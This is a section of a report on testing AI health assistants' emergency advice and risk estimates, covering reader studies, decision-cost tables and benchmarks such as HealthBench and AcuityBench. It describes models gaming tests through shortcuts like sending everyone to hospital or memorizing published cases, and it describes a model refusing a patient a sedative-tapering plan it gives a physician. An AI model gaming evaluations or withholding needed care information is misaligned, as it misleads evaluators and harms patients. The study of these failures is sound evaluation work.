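A tester can find out what estimate each reply conveys by showing it to people who haven't seen the case and limiting their reading time. These readers then state how likely they think the emergency is, what they would do and how soon. The tester can score their probabilities with the Brier score, even for replies that use only words.

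Calm volunteers are an imperfect substitute for frightened people. Testing on people with urgent symptoms would be unethical, since it could delay their care. A staged emergency with a running clock is probably the closest safe alternative, but its results may still differ from how people behave in a real one.

### Counting the cost of decisions

The assistant's advice can cause two kinds of harm, missed emergencies and false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain and 50 of them are having heart attacks. The table shows the calculation with the illustrative values from the ambulance decision, where a missed heart attack is 49 times as bad as a needless trip, and again with a ratio of 150.

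| Assistant | Missed | Needless trips | Cost at 49 | Cost at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 300 | 496 | 900 |
| B | 1 | 600 | 649 | 750 |
| Sends everyone | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Sends nobody | 50 | 0 | 2,450 | 7,500 |

Assistant B misses three fewer heart attacks than assistant A but leads to 300 extra trips, so the two are equal if one missed heart attack counts as much as 100 extra trips. A is better at a ratio of 49 and B at 150. The tester should publish both counts so that readers can apply their own ratio. Where possible, the counts should reflect what people said they would do after reading the advice, not just what the assistant advised.

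Flores and colleagues point out that good decisions require calibration only around the action threshold. If the threshold is 2%, stating 1% when the risk is 3% changes the decision, but stating 40% when the risk is 60% doesn't. Low estimates therefore deserve especially careful checking. The second error is still unacceptable, because it gives a wrong figure to a person who asked for it.

### HealthBench and other existing tests

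The best-known test of health conversations is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Two of HealthBench's seven themes are directly relevant. One assesses whether a model recognizes emergencies without escalating unnecessarily, and the other assesses whether it expresses uncertainty when the situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

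HealthBench's emergency theme has a good mix of cases. Of its 482 conversations, 453 have a clear majority label from physicians, and You and colleagues count 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 that depend on further facts. But HealthBench grades replies against physicians' opinions, not against what happened to patients, so it can't show whether risk estimates are calibrated. Its scoring also lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a thorough explanation could make up for leaving "call an ambulance" until the last line.

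Physicians often disagree when grading assistants' answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed in 25.8% of gradings for emergencies and 19.2% for uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. To reduce disagreement, a tester could give graders the full case record while showing the assistant only the short message. This might help only slightly, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

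The successor, HealthBench Professional, is less relevant to this problem. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as a set of 525 cases in which clinicians ask professional questions. It may help a hospital choose a tool for its doctors, but it doesn't test how an assistant answers a frightened person at home.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by combining HealthBench's emergency theme with four other datasets, for 914 cases in total. Twelve models either picked one of four urgency levels or replied freely, and another model judged how urgent the advice in the free replies was. The table shows how often three of the twelve models under-triaged the 527 clear cases.

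| Model | Picking a level | Replying freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% |

All 12 models under-triaged more often in free replies than in forced choices, and all gave fewer needlessly urgent recommendations. In emergencies, they often began with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and only later mentioned the signs that call for emergency care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite with the asthma case, where free replies were safer than forced choices. AcuityBench is stronger evidence about the general pattern because it covers far more cases, although its result depends on how the judging model classified each reply. That model agreed with human graders at least as often as the graders agreed with each other.

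AcuityBench also includes 217 cases on which emergency physicians disagreed. The models' answers generally varied less than the physicians', so they understated the uncertainty. But AcuityBench doesn't require a percentage, and its correct answers are again physicians' judgments.

The test by You et al. scores probabilities for the right response rather than for the risk of a medical event. It also showed that the models often failed to recognize when they needed more information, a weakness that the other scores could hide. At 37 points, the right response was to ask for more information, but GPT Sol recognized only 10 of them, Jev three and Gemini 2.5 Flash none. When the researchers asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it correctly answered no at 36 of the 37 points, but it also answered no in 54 of the 98 cases that already had enough. For the man with the tight chest,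 unnecessary questions would delay the ambulance. The researchers had turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models might do better in normal use.

Tests that score only the final answer miss this problem. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a study of 21 models that were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping other possibilities open. An assistant that settles early on a diagnosis of a strained muscle will be right most of the time and could do well on a test of final answers.

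In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that calibration should be a standard criterion for all language models. They want every benchmark to publish a calibration score beside its main result, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. This would usually take little extra effort, because it requires only a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration, but later releases did not.

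The proposal is sensible, but it would only partly solve the problem in emergencies. It concerns an assistant's confidence in its answers, and good calibration of that confidence may not extend to risk estimates, as Lee and colleagues found. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present an argument and report no new experiments. They leave open how to measure confidence and correctness in free text, which is how an assistant answers the man. A developer could apply the same formulas to risk estimates by checking whether the event happened instead of whether the answer was right.

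### Shortcuts and biased graders

Once developers train a model to do well on a test, it may learn shortcuts that raise the score without making the replies better.

| Shortcut | What it improves | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending everyone to hospital | Missed emergencies | False alarms on harmless look-alikes |
| Giving everyone the average risk | ECE | Brier score and AUC |
| Never giving a number | False precision | Share of direct requests answered |
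| Giving very wide time ranges | Share of ranges containing the outcome | Interval score |
| Memorizing published cases | Almost every score | New, unpublished cases |

An assistant can more easily score well by withholding information if a test penalizes only false statements. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) therefore scores the harm from what a reply gets wrong separately from the harm from what it leaves out, using 60 scenarios and six models. In one example, a model gives a physician a complete plan for gradually stopping a sedative but refuses it to the patient who needs it. An emergency test could similarly count it as an error when the assistant withholds a useful rate.

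Graders can bias the results by rewarding confident prose. Even a grader checking for false precision might prefer "17.3%" to "somewhere between 5% and 30%". This is most likely when criteria are vague, such as "communicates risk well", because graders may then fall back on their general impression, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns. A criterion such as "states the risk no more precisely than to the nearest five percentage points" leaves less room for that. Length can also sway automated graders, so HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for it.

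A tester can measure whether graders favor confident-sounding replies by giving them two versions of the same reply. Both contain the same advice and the same estimate, but one sounds certain and the other states what the assistant doesn't know. If graders consistently score the confident version higher, they are rewarding tone, and a model trained on those scores would learn to sound sure.
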